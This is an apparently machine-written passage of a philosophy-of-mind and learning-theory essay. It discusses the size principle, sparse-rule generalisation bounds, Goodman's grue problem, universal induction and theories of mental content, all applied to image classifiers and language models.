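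In 2011 John Spencer and colleagues questioned the result. They showed the examples one at a time instead of side by side, and the effect reversed. They suggested that seeing objects together helps people notice and remember what the objects share, without any reasoning about samples. Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 50 people each and reproduced both findings. The order of the trials mattered most. When the single-example trials came first, three examples narrowed people's choices by 1.10 to 1.43 standard deviations, whether the objects appeared together or in sequence. When the three-example trials came first, the effect disappeared or reversed. Lewis and Frank think that people who had already seen three similar objects remembered them, and so did not treat the later object as the only example.

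Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed the same data and found that timing has a separate effect. People generalise more broadly when the examples come in sequence. The size principle alone does not predict this, because the examples are the same either way. Caplan also notes that Spencer's group found no significant further narrowing between three and six sequential examples, although the formula implies a large change in the odds. His rival model builds a word's meaning from the features a learner notices, giving more weight to those shared by several visible objects. It reproduces the narrowing without assuming anything about sampling.

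These experiments are good evidence that people narrow their guesses after several similar examples, but weaker evidence that they do so by calculating likelihoods. Whether the inference is justified depends on whether the examples really are a random sample of the kind.

### When the examples are not a sample of the kind

Xu and Tenenbaum describe a study that varied who chose the examples. In one condition, an experimenter pointed to three similar objects and called each one a fep. In the other, the experimenter labelled one object and offered the child a sticker for finding two more feps. The children picked objects that looked like the first, and the experimenter confirmed that they were right. Both groups had seen nearly the same labelled objects, but only the first group restricted the word to the narrow kind. Adults did the same.

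The second group was right to generalise more broadly. The children did not know what the word meant, so their choices could not be a random sample of feps. They would have picked the same objects whether the word named the narrow kind or the wider one. The examples are therefore equally likely under every kind that contains them, whatever its size, so more examples of the same sort do not favour the narrow kind.

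The dog classifier's training photographs also fit two kinds, dogs and canids. Suppose the engineers had drawn photographs at random from everything the labellers would call "dog", and that a tenth of all photographs of canids show wild ones. If the labellers had canids in mind, the probability of getting 50 photographs with no wild canid would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so the absence of wild canids would be strong evidence that the label meant dogs. But suppose the photographs came from a kennel club's website. No wild canid could have appeared in them whatever the labellers had in mind, so the absence of wild canids is not evidence for either kind. A learner that wrongly assumed random sampling would still become more confident with every photograph that the label meant dogs.

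In the cow example, the size principle may favour "cow on grass", a kind that nobody intended. "Cow", "grass", "cow on grass" and "cow or grass" all fit the labels, but "cow on grass" has the fewest members. If the examples were sampled at random, it would be a coincidence for every cow to be standing on grass unless the label covered only cows on grass. In fact, the cows are on grass because farmers keep them in fields, which the size principle doesn't take into account.

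### A theorem about sparse rules

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, make an assumption about the rule instead and let the training examples come from any distribution. Their opening example is a network trained on labelled photographs of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel is always red. The network may have learned to distinguish cats from dogs, or it may have learned a rule that gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the wrong one when it is yellow. Both rules fit every training label, and a network can represent either about as easily, yet nobody expects a real network to start calling cats dogs when the pixel changes.

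They describe each input by n features (n was the number of examples in the size principle). A rule is k-sparse if it depends on at most k of them. Let f be the true rule and h the one the learner ends up with, and suppose both are k-sparse and belong to the same family of rules. Let d be the family's VC dimension for any fixed choice of k features, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. The number of training examples must be at least of the order of

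(d + k log n)/ε,

ignoring a constant and some logarithmic factors. With that many examples, it is very likely that every k-sparse rule in the family that fits all the training labels is wrong on at most a share ε of new inputs.

The term k log n appears because the learner doesn't know in advance which k of the n features matter. There are at most nᵏ ways to choose them, and the logarithm of nᵏ is k log n. The term therefore grows slowly as irrelevant features are added, and going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it.

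The guarantee covers the training distribution and any test distribution that matches it on the features that f or h uses, even if the other features change completely. Whether f and h disagree about an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses, so if the combinations of those features are equally frequent in training and testing, disagreements are too.

Matching only on the features that f uses would not be enough, because the odd rule about cats and dogs uses the top-left pixel, which the true rule ignores. When that pixel is yellow, the odd rule gets every photograph wrong.

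### How sparsity rules out grue

Aaronson and colleagues model the grue problem with two features. One is the time t. The other is "emeraldness" e, which is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. A rule outputs 1 for green and 0 for blue. Every observation so far comes from before a date T, and two rules fit all of them:

- green: the output is e at all times
- grue: the output is e before T and 1 − e from T onwards

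The green rule uses one feature and the grue rule uses two, so if k = 1, the grue rule is not among the candidates. The green rule does not use t, so the guarantee holds no matter how much later the new stones are found, as long as the proportion of emeralds stays the same.

The sapphires are needed because a gemologist who had seen only emeralds could also fit the notebook with the rule that everything is green, which uses no features.

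The theorem shows that if the colour depends on only one of the two features, a learner restricted to such rules will find the right one. It does not show that emeralds will stay green. If emeralds were grue, this learner would be wrong about every stone after T. With k = 2, both rules would be candidates, but the guarantee would not cover the grue rule on later stones, because that rule uses the time and all the training examples come from before T. Choosing k = 1 excludes grue, and the observations from before T do not justify that choice.

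The researchers also extend the theorem to cases where no sparse rule fits perfectly. The bound on the test error then includes the lowest combined error that any single sparse rule has on the training and test data. If every sparse rule does badly on one or the other, the bound guarantees little, and we cannot tell from the training data whether this is so.

### Two equally sparse cues

For the photographs of cows, setting k = 1 still leaves two candidates, "cow" and "grass", which use one feature each.

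Suppose half the training photographs show a cow on grass and the other half show neither. In the test photographs, half still contain a cow and half still contain grass, but the two now occur independently. Each feature is as common as before, yet the grass rule is wrong on half the photographs. The theorem still holds. If "cow" is the true rule and the learner has found "grass", the theorem requires the joint distribution of cow and grass to match between training and test, and here it doesn't, because no training photograph showed a cow without grass. Aaronson and colleagues point out that different rules that fit the data may carry over to different test distributions. The grass rule would carry over to places where cows and grass still go together.

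A weaker version of the theorem allows the mixed cases to be rare in training instead of absent. If each mixed case makes up 0.5 per cent of the training photographs and 25 per cent of the test photographs, it is 50 times rarer in training, and the learner needs slightly more than 50 times as many examples. With enough exceptions in the data, the grass rule no longer fits and the problem disappears. But this holds only for a learner that looks for a sparse rule with no exceptions. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained kept to the simple cue and probably memorised many of its exceptions, and a rule with a long list of memorised exceptions is not sparse.

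A test on census data suggests that sparsity can help in practice. The researchers trained a simple model on records from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and tested it on records from Texas. The data had 711 columns, and a training penalty controlled how many the model used.

| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
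| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The models with 102 and 702 columns did almost equally well on held-out Californians, so an engineer with data only from California would have had no reason to prefer the sparser one. The sparsest model was not the best in Texas. Aaronson and colleagues treat the result as an association. They could not check whether the theorem's condition held, because nobody knows which features the true rule uses.

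### Sparse in which coordinates?

The number of features a rule uses depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose an instrument records the sum t + e and the difference t − e instead of t and e. The green rule must then subtract the second reading from the first and halve the result to recover emeraldness, so it now uses two features, even though the stones haven't changed. This problem is common in neural networks because the first layer often mixes the inputs into new combinations.

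The researchers therefore prove a second version of the theorem for subspace juntas, which are rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the features. The green rule depends on one weighted sum whether the features are t and e or their sum and difference. In this version, the training and test data must match on all the weighted sums that either rule uses, and on any combination of those sums.

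This makes the result less sensitive to the choice of coordinates, but without a further restriction it also allows the grue rule again. Suppose time runs from 0 to 100, T is 30, and z = t + 100e. Sapphires then have values of z below 100, and emeralds have values from 100 up. The grue rule outputs "green" exactly when z is at least 30 and less than 130, so it needs only one weighted sum, like the green rule. To exclude it, the learner could allow only rules that compare a weighted sum with a single threshold, since grue needs two. Aaronson and colleagues need some restriction of this kind anyway. In their example, a fixed rule alternates between 0 and 1 along one weighted sum. Changing the weights lets this rule label any number of inputs in any way, so no number of examples is enough for their guarantee.

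### Goodman's objection again

Goodman argued that which predicates look simple depends on which ones we take as basic, and the objection applies directly to sparsity. Let s be 0 before T and 1 afterwards, and let c be 1 for emeralds before T and sapphires afterwards, and 0 otherwise. Someone who described stones by s and c could state the grue rule using c alone, but would need both features for the green rule. With k = 1, this person would use the same theorem to conclude that emeralds are grue. The subspace version would not prevent this, because c is not a weighted sum of s and e.

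Aaronson and colleagues recognise the difficulty and respond by assuming that we experience the world through distinguished features, such as what we see and hear. This resembles Scorzato's proposal that we have less choice about what we can measure than about how we define our words, and it gives some reason to treat e as more basic than c. The assumption is harder to apply to a network that learns from photographs. Its input features are pixel values, and whether a cow is present depends on thousands of them. "Cow" could become a single feature in a later layer, but only if training had already led the network to represent cows.

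The objection applies less to the size principle. The number of Dalmatians is the same in every language, so someone who prefers grue cannot make a kind smaller by renaming it. But the size principle does not determine which sets count as kinds. Xu and Tenenbaum built their tree from the students' ratings of how similar the objects were, so the model starts with the human sense of similarity that Quine described. A community with a different sense of similarity would produce a different tree.

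Goodman's example also shows a limit of the sampling assumption. Every emerald examined so far belongs to the kind "emerald examined before T", which is smaller than the kind "emerald". If these stones were a random sample of all emeralds, past and future, it would be very unlikely that none came from after T, and the size principle would favour the smaller kind. But none came from after T because nobody can examine a stone from the future, so a sample taken today cannot be a random sample of a kind that includes future things.

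### Universal induction

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that relying on experience to teach a learner which features and kinds to use only moves the problem back. Using past problems to learn which assumptions to make is itself a learning problem, so the no-free-lunch result applies to it as well.

In a toy model of evolution, each creature carries a fixed rule that turns a whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range, or into the same one. A creature survives the day only if its rule returns the number it was given. After three days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor gets those three numbers right. If the original population contained every possible rule in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 gets a new number right on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection removed the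 creatures that failed but did not make the rest any better at new cases. For the survivors to do better than chance, the original population must have contained a larger share of rules that get both those three numbers and new ones right.

Restricting the learner to a small family of rules does not solve the problem either. The rule "return x" fits the three observations, and so does "return the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19". For the input 0, the first rule returns 0 and the second returns 9. Each belongs to a family of 361 rules, so family size gives no reason to prefer either.

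Their own answer starts from Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It averages the predictions of all possible computer programs and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of about 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. Suppose we measure the loss on each prediction as for a classifier, but with base-2 logarithms. Because the average includes every program, its total loss over any sequence of data exceeds that of a given ℓ-bit program by at most about ℓ bits. No computer can carry out the method exactly, because that would require determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which is known as the halting problem.

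The length of a program depends on the programming language, so Goodman's objection applies again. In response, Ebtekar and colleagues replace simplicity with accessibility. They give the learner a store of everything it already has access to, which they call its information vantage point, and measure the length of programs that can use this store. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who has memorised the play can specify it with the words "Text of Hamlet". Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, a rival method can beat this learner only by as much as the rival's code contains information about the data that is missing from the store, so a method that did much better would have had part of the answer built in.

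This strong result shows what a learner can reasonably aim for, but not that green is the right kind. A community whose store was full of predictions about grue would have short programs for grue, and the theorem would apply to them as well as to us, at least until T. The constant can also be larger than the few bits that separate two short programs, such as those for green and grue. The researchers claim only that no accessible alternative is much better than their learner, not that it will predict accurately.

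The title claims that understanding generalisation *requires* universal induction, which is more than the theorem proves. The result on sparse rules explains some cases of generalisation without universal induction, although Ebtekar and colleagues could fairly ask what justifies assuming sparsity. They also cite a proof that a disproportionate share of a wide network's parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could compute. This suggests a bias towards simple functions before training begins. They leave open whether this bias extends to short programs in general, and what it implies for the training methods engineers use.

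The guarantee also assumes that the learner is given the right answer after each prediction. Suppose the grue program is 20 bits longer than the green one, so it starts with about a millionth of the green program's weight. If the first emerald after T is blue, the learner will have given blue a probability of about one in a million. It loses about 20 bits on that emerald, then switches to grue and loses almost nothing on later ones. Its total loss is within the bound, although it was confidently wrong about the first case that distinguished the two kinds. A classifier that opens a gate for dogs may get no correction after it lets in a wolf, and the bound then doesn't limit how many more it lets in.

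## Whether function, learning history or naturalness fixes the kind

A bias towards simple rules may explain why a classifier outputs "cow" for an empty meadow, but whether that output is a mistake depends on what the classifier's concept is about. Philosophers have proposed several things that could determine this, mostly with people and animals in mind, and we can apply each proposal to the same network.

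The network trained on photographs in which every cow stood on grass later labelled an empty meadow and a snooker table "cow", but not a cow on sand. An internal state, R, produces its "cow" output. Engineers who wanted a cow detector will count both "cow" labels as errors. But does R have a content that makes them errors, regardless of what the engineers wanted?

### The disjunction problem

On the crudest causal theory, a state is about whatever causes it. This leads to the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing along a street and takes it for a cat. On this theory, because the paper caused the state, the state means "cat or crumpled paper", and the person has made no mistake. Each new cause adds another "or" to the content, which gives the problem its name.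 R would cover meadows and snooker tables in the same way, and the network could never misclassify anything.

A theory that allows for mistakes has to exclude some causes of a representation from its content, including some that involve no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of a dog without being mistaken for one. Likewise, an engineer can produce R by setting the activity of the network's units by hand, without showing the network a picture.

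Dennis Stampe suggested in 1977 that only causes that operate under normal conditions determine what a state means. This would exclude a fox seen through fog, but not the photograph of the meadow, which is sharp and well lit. Fodor also asked why a state that means "dog" in good light should still mean "dog" in fog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one could equally say it means "dog" in good light and "dog or fox" in fog.

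### What happened during learning

Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state gets its content during a learning period. A teacher shows the learner dogs and makes sure that foxes, stuffed dogs and other look-alikes do not trigger the same state. By the end, the state occurs only when a dog is present, so the probability of a dog, given the state, is 1. The state keeps this content afterwards, so if a fox triggers it, the learner has made a mistake.

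Critics objected that nobody can say when learning ends, since children mix correct and incorrect uses of a word for a long time. This is less of a problem for a classifier, because its engineers know exactly when they stopped updating the parameters.

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, raised an objection that does apply to classifiers. Suppose a student finishes training and then mistakes a fox for a dog. If the same fox had turned up just before training ended, it would have triggered the same state. We could therefore say that the student had learned a concept that covers both dogs and foxes, and that no fox happened to appear during training. Engineers can run this test on a classifier by saving a copy of the network from just before the last update and showing it the empty meadow.

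Fodor's student is in the same position as a network whose training set never separates two kinds. Suppose R occurred for all the training photographs labelled "cow" and for no others, and all of those photographs also showed grass. Then the probability of a cow given R was 1 during training, and so was the probability of grass.

Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected the student about the fox, but the teacher would have done so only because they had dogs in mind. Dretske wanted to explain how a physical state can come to be about anything, so he could not rely on thoughts that were already about dogs. We may be willing to rely on the labellers' thoughts when we interpret a classifier, but then their intention selects the kind, as it did in the appeal to causal relevance, and the learning period only conveys that selection to the classifier.

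Under Dretske's theory, if several conditions were all certain given R, then R is also, roughly speaking, about the most specific one, which logically implies the others. "Cow on grass" implies both "cow" and "grass", so R is about cows on grass. The size principle favoured the same unintended kind. If all the photographs came from before 2020, "cow on grass before 2020" would be even more specific.

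Jesse Prinz's theory, which Artiga (2012) describes as inspired by Dretske's learning period, combines present and past causes. It holds that a concept is about something if the two reliably go together and that thing also caused the concept to form. This explains why an Earth dweller's concept of water excludes XYZ, the look-alike liquid on Twin Earth, which would trigger the concept but had no part in its origin. The same requirement excludes snooker tables from what R is about, because they were absent from the training photographs. But it cannot distinguish between kinds that were present in every photograph, such as grass and green textures.

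### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he developed from 1987 onwards, does not use history. Foxes sometimes trigger the thought of a dog, but only because dogs trigger it and foxes can look like dogs. If dogs stopped triggering the thought, foxes would stop too, whereas a person who learned to tell foxes apart would still think of dogs on seeing dogs. A state X is therefore about dogs if:

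1. it is a law that dogs cause X;
2. anything else that causes X does so only because dogs do, and not the other way round;
3. this dependence holds at a single time and is not just a matter of what happened first.

Fodor needed the third condition because of cases like Pavlov's. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food once did, but the dog's salivation is not a thought about food.

This theory has the unwelcome result that grass is a better candidate than cows for what R is about. A meadow without a cow triggers R, but a cow on sand hardly does. If the network stopped responding to grass, cows in fields would no longer trigger R, whereas meadows would still trigger it even if all the cows moved to the beach. The response to cows therefore depends on the response to grass. The network would never have come to respond to grass if people had not labelled cows, but the third condition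 makes this irrelevant.

The same reasoning then favours green texture over grass, because grass triggers R through its texture, and the snooker table shows that the texture can trigger R without grass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar difficulty with perception, since dogs trigger thoughts of dogs only through how they look or sound. It also reports an objection from Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa that an electrode could trigger almost any brain state, regardless of what else triggers it, which would violate the second condition and leave the state without content. R has the same problem if some noise-like image triggers it without any green texture.

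Adams and Aizawa also apply Fodor's theory to jade. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, anything that stopped one from triggering the concept would have stopped the other. Because this dependence was symmetric, the concept could not have been about either mineral. It could not have been about jade in the wider sense either, since jade would also have stopped triggering it if either mineral had. On Fodor's theory, then, a jade collector in 1850 had no concept of jadeite, nephrite or jade.

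### Theories that use only probabilities

Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, systematically tested whether a better formula could find the right content in the correlations. They considered theories that use only probabilities and the fact that the candidates can cause the state. To solve the disjunction problem, a theory had to be able to assign the state the content "dog" rather than "dog or fox". To solve the distality problem, it had to be able to assign the dog as the content, rather than the image on the retina or whatever caused the dog to be there.

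They started with eight theories, two of which turned out to be equivalent.

| A state is about the condition that | Can solve the disjunction problem | Can solve the distality problem |
|---|---|---|
| is certain, given the state | No | No |
| makes the state certain | Yes | No |
| makes the state more probable | Yes | No |
| is most probable, given the state | No | Yes |
| makes the state most probable | Yes | No |
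| gains the most probability from the state | Yes | No |
| adds the most probability to the state | Yes | No |

The fourth theory fails the first test because a disjunction is always at least as probable as either of its parts. If dogs cause nine tenths of a state's occurrences and foxes cause the rest, then given the state, the probability of "dog" is 0.9 and the probability of "dog or fox" is 1. The fifth theory can avoid this problem. In one of Roche and Sober's examples, the state's probability is 1 given the first cause, 0.15 given the second, and 0.33 given one or the other, so the theory picks the first cause alone. But the fifth theory fails the second test. The dog affects the state only through the retinal image, and the state is more probable given the image than given the dog, so the theory picks the image.

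Roche and Sober then combined the eight theories in 240 ways, requiring a condition to meet several of the criteria at once or at least one of them. None passed both tests. This is a serious failure, because a theory passes a test if it gives the right answer for even one possible set of probabilities. They found a formula, based on squared probabilities, that passes both tests, but they do not recommend it, and it fails the disjunction test if we assume that foxes also make the state more probable.

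The cow classifier is an even harder case. Roche and Sober assume that nothing is both a dog and a fox, so the two causes can have different probabilities. In the training photographs, cows and grass are either both present or both absent. They therefore have the same probability and the same joint probability with R, so no theory that uses only these probabilities can distinguish them. If we calculate the probabilities over all photographs, including those of meadows and beaches, R correlates much more strongly with grass than with cows. But then we need a reason to choose one collection of photographs over the other, and the probabilities do not provide one.

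### Function and the frog

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump. Hearts exist because pumping, not thumping, helped our ancestors survive. A damaged heart still has this function even if it can no longer pump. Teleosemantics is a family of theories that use functions of this kind to explain content. If a state has the function of occurring when food is nearby, it is mistaken when it occurs without food, however often this happens.

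Functions can come from processes other than evolution. Dretske, in his later work, and David Papineau allow functions that come from learning, and Justin Garson allows those that come from the selection of connections in the brain. Training a network is similar enough to these processes for the theory to apply. An update makes the network more likely to respond in ways that lowered the loss, which explains why R responds as it does.

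The usual test case is a frog that flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Most such things in its habitat are flies, and flies are food. The state that triggers the tongue could therefore be about flies, food, or small dark moving things. If the frog snaps at an inedible pellet, it has made a mistake if the state is about flies or food, but not if it is about small dark moving things.

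Fodor argued that natural selection could not determine whether frogs snap at flies or at small dark moving things. If the flies in the habitat were also the only small dark moving things there, snapping at one was exactly as useful as snapping at the other. The standard reply is that selection depends on causes. The heart's pumping and thumping also occurred together, but only pumping kept animals alive. This reply works for hearts but is not enough for frogs. The frog got food by responding to the fly's appearance, so both the appearance and the food helped cause its success.

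Ruth Millikan decides what a state is about by looking at its consumer, the system that uses the state. The frog's feeding system did its job only when there was food where the frog snapped, so the state is about food. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau applies the same idea to monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. These are good ways to avoid leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, so the calls are about those predators.

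Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. Natural selection can only favour a response that an animal has, and a frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, not to nutrition, so the state is about small, dark, moving things. The frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly. The state would still be mistaken if something large and looming caused it, and a frog with a damaged brain may try to catch an experimenter's hand. Nicholas Agar combines the two answers and holds that the state is about small, dark, moving food.

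Paul Pietroski invented a case that challenges Millikan's answer. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the sight of red so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state is about the absence of snorf, although a kimu may never have seen one and would walk up to a red flag surrounded by snorf. Millikan accepts this consequence. On Neander's theory, the state is about red.

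In the classifier, grass corresponds to red, and the presence of a cow corresponds to the absence of snorf. R responds to green texture, and these responses lowered the loss because the picture contained a cow and the labeller had written "cow". On Neander's theory, R is therefore about green texture, and the network is right about both the meadow and the snooker table. Millikan's theory requires us to identify the consumer. If the consumer is the part of the system that produces the label, it succeeded in training only when its output matched the labeller's. Since the labellers were looking for cows, R is about cows, and the network is wrong about both the meadow and the snooker table. If the labellers had been marking pasture instead, R in an identical network would be about pasture on the same theory.

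Neither answer is obviously wrong. Neander's answer describes what the network picks up from the image, and Millikan's explains why training kept the response. *Seeing Past Causes* defends a version of teleosemantics that allows both. On this version, a state's function is to vary with something that need not cause the state. In training, R varied with both cows and grass, so it can be about either, and the different contents serve different explanatory aims. This seems sensible, but it means there is no single answer to whether responding to the meadow was a mistake.

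It also matters whether a state can be wrong every time. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, gives the example of colour. Objects may have no colours, in which case our experience misrepresents them in the same way whenever we look. She argues that theories like those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have difficulty allowing for this. An engineer who thinks the network mistakes every meadow for a cow is attributing the same kind of error to it. On Neander's theory, such an error is impossible if the network has responded to green texture from the start.

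All these theories make content depend on history. Donald Davidson imagined a Swampman, an exact physical copy of himself that forms by chance when particles collide in a swamp. Swampman talks just as Davidson would, but his states have no functions, so on these theories he has no thoughts. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the trained network's exact parameters, the new network would give the same output as the trained one for every photograph, but on these theories none of its outputs could be a mistake. Defenders reply that we should not trust our intuitions about such improbable cases. The consequence is also easier to accept for a classifier than for Swampman, because nobody needs to regard a classifier as having thoughts.

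### Naturalness

David Lewis argued in the early 1980s that the world helps determine what our words and thoughts are about. He held that the right interpretation of a word has to fit how people use it, but should also assign it as natural a property as possible. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. The longer another property's definition in terms of these would have to be, the less natural it is. On this view, "green" means green rather than grue, even if both properties fit everything anyone has said about emeralds and nobody has ever thought about grue.

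This measure is hard to apply to ordinary kinds. A definition of "cow" or "grass" in terms of particles would be unimaginably long. We have no idea which would be longer, and it seems odd that the meaning of a child's word should depend on the answer. People also have words for unnatural kinds, such as "pet" and "weed". Lewis can answer that the use of these words outweighs naturalness, but then we need to know how much misfit with use a gain in naturalness can outweigh. Even if we could measure both, a critic could ask why naturalness should affect what a speaker means when the speaker has no interest in it.

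Millikan's *Thoughts of Real Kinds* describes a form of naturalness that does not depend on physics. The members of what she calls a real kind resemble one another for a reason, so what we learn about one is probably true of the next. Dogs are alike because they share ancestors, and chairs are alike because people copy earlier chairs and build them for similar bodies. Red triangles are a mere class, so if one turned out to be sweet, we would have no reason to expect the next to be.

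Suppose we require that R be about a real kind, and choose the one that best fits its responses. This rules out green texture, because lawns and snooker tables have little else in common. It also rules out "cow or grass". Cows and grass are both real kinds, but grass fits the responses much better, so R is about grass. The network is then right about the meadow and wrong about the snooker table, and it misses an example when it rejects a field of dry grass. The requirement therefore decides between grass and green texture, which experiments on the network could not do.

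The requirement helps less when kinds are nested, because dogs and canids are both real kinds and each supports its own generalisations. Robert Rupert restricts his probabilistic theory to natural kinds to exclude disjunctions such as "dog or fox", but this restriction cannot exclude canids. It is also unclear why a network's states should be about real kinds. People need concepts that support many predictions, whereas a classifier predicts only the label, and a green texture was a good basis for that prediction in training.

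### Cappelen and Dever on the meaning of an AI's output

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply theories of reference directly to AI. They imagine a bank that uses a neural network called SmartCredit to decide that an applicant, Lucie, is a high risk. They ask what makes the network's output about the property of being high risk.

Their answer adapts Kripke's baptism. SmartCredit never points at anything and has no intention to use a word as others do, so they look to its training history for something that plays a similar part. People labelled past cases "high risk" or "low risk", and a scoring rule rewarded the network for agreeing with the labels. This connected its output to the property of being high risk.

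Cappelen and Dever use function to explain predication, the act of applying a property to something. On their account, training against labels determines which property SmartCredit's output is about, but SmartCredit must also apply that property to Lucie, so that the output describes her as high risk. They suggest that a state does this if its function is to produce judgements that guide action, such as refusing a loan. They leave open whether that function comes from the designers' intentions, from whatever keeps the system in use, or from the joint purposes of the system and the people who use it.

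They acknowledge that this leaves much to settle. Suppose a programmer labels three reliable borrowers "high risk" by mistake. The output might be about the property the programmer had in mind, or about the property shared by all the cases with that label, which would be "high risk or one of these three people". The choice of scoring rule may matter as well. If the network gives a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01 to a case that is in fact high risk, the penalty rises by less than 2 per cent under the Brier score but by 50 per cent under the log loss. Two networks trained on the same labels under different rules could therefore track different properties.

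In the cow example, the labellers had in mind the property of being a cow, but the photographs labelled "cow" all share several properties, including showing a cow, showing grass and showing a cow on grass. To choose between such options, Cappelen and Dever propose the interpretation that gives the system's users the most knowledge. This principle could favour "grass", which the engineers would not expect, if people used the network in a region full of empty meadows. Users there would usually be right if they took the output to mean "grass" but often wrong if they took it to mean "cow". The content of R would then depend partly on where people used the network.

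### Whether there is a fact to find

The table compares what the accounts imply about the same network.

| Account | What R is about | Meadow | Snooker table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske's learning period | Cow on grass | Mistake | Mistake |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | Green texture, or nothing | Not a mistake | Not a mistake |
| Millikan's consumers | Cow | Mistake | Mistake |
| Neander's responses | Green texture | Not a mistake | Not a mistake |
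| Best-fitting real kind | Grass | Not a mistake | Mistake |
| Cappelen and Dever, using the labellers' intentions | Cow | Mistake | Mistake |

The accounts agree about the photographs, the labels and every output, but disagree about which of these facts matter, so no further experiment on the network would settle the dispute. One response is that there is no fact about whether R is about cows, grass or green texture. Daniel Dennett accepts this kind of indeterminacy in frogs, and Bergman (2024) argues that teleosemantics can accept it too. In a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Frances Egan argues more generally that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out contents as precise as the ones we assume mental states have.

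This view fits R rather well. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* counts it as a defect if a theory assigns a state several contents when science and common sense assign it only one, but neither assigns only one to R. The view also allows some definite mistakes. If a noise-like image triggers R, the network is wrong whether R is about cows, grass or green texture. Similarly, a word that partially refers to several kinds can still be plainly false of something outside all of them. Only cases on which the candidates disagree, such as the meadow, have no answer.

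The drawback is that some questions that seem to make sense would have no answer either. For example, we could no longer ask whether the copy of BERT that got every swapped sentence wrong had the wrong concept or misapplied the right one. Engineers could still ask whether some part of a network responds to cows and another part overrides it, which might be all they need to know to repair it. They could also stop attributing content to the network and treat its output as evidence, as we treat smoke as evidence of fire.

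Cappelen and Dever discuss this last option using the example of a detector trained to recognize stop signs. They object that we have no right to call it a *stop sign* detector. Training shows only that it responds to some property that went with stop signs in the training photographs, and slightly altered images show that one can occur without the other. A user who treats the output as evidence still has to decide what it is evidence of, and for which photographs. Cappelen and Dever suspect that a full answer would come close to a theory of content.

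The view is much harder to accept when applied to people. When we say that the network was wrong about the meadow by the engineers' standard, we assume that the engineers' concept is definitely a concept of cows. But their brains also learned from a limited sample, and the theories in the table were designed for brains. If these theories leave R's content open because of how R learned, they may also leave the content of the engineers' concept open, which would make the standard less definite than it seemed.

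Anyone who accepts indeterminacy in networks but not in people needs a relevant difference between them, and Papineau suggests one. He thinks content is indeterminate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires. In people, he uses desires to work out what beliefs are about. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge, the belief behind the action is true if going there would satisfy the desire, which requires food in the fridge. R serves no desire of the network's own, so this method gives it no content. But the method may not be precise enough for people. A farmer who wants milk will be satisfied only if the animal in the field is a cow that gives milk, and this doesn't settle whether the farmer's belief is about cows, dairy cows or anything one can milk.

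## Whether a language model takes over its kinds from human speakers

The farmer's desire for milk may leave open whether the farmer's belief is about cows or dairy cows, but the farmer also has the word "cow", learned from people who already used it for cows. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" applied to elms because he relied on speakers who knew the difference. A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a large collection of human writing. If it can borrow the reference of its words as Putnam did, it may escape the qua problem.

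Whoever introduces a word, as Adam did with "elephant", faces the problem of singling out the kind it refers to. People who learned the word from him did not have to single out the kind again. If a model counts as one of these later speakers, it would also use "elephant" to refer to elephants, however Adam managed to single them out.

Gaps in the model's training text would then matter less than gaps in a classifier's photographs. The dog classifier's examples did not determine whether its label covered wolves, but a model whose training text never mentioned wolves would still have a word "dog" that does not apply to them.

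### Text with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend this idea with a pair of cases. In one, ants crawling through sand leave a trail that by chance looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to someone. He has just read it in a very short article and knows nothing else about Peano. Gödel proved the result, so Luke's one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Even so, Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference by the history of the name, which Luke got from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

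Many people doubt that a model's words refer to anything, because the model receives only strings of symbols, and their arrangement does not determine what they are about. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings also have a history, since people who were talking about Peano wrote them. This is true whether or not the model has access to that fact, and Luke had no access to it either.

On their view, whether a model refers depends on whether it belongs to the speech community. They leave that question open and do not claim to have proved that models refer. Membership might require drawing the usual inferences, for example from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", but connections between words are what a language model is best placed to learn.

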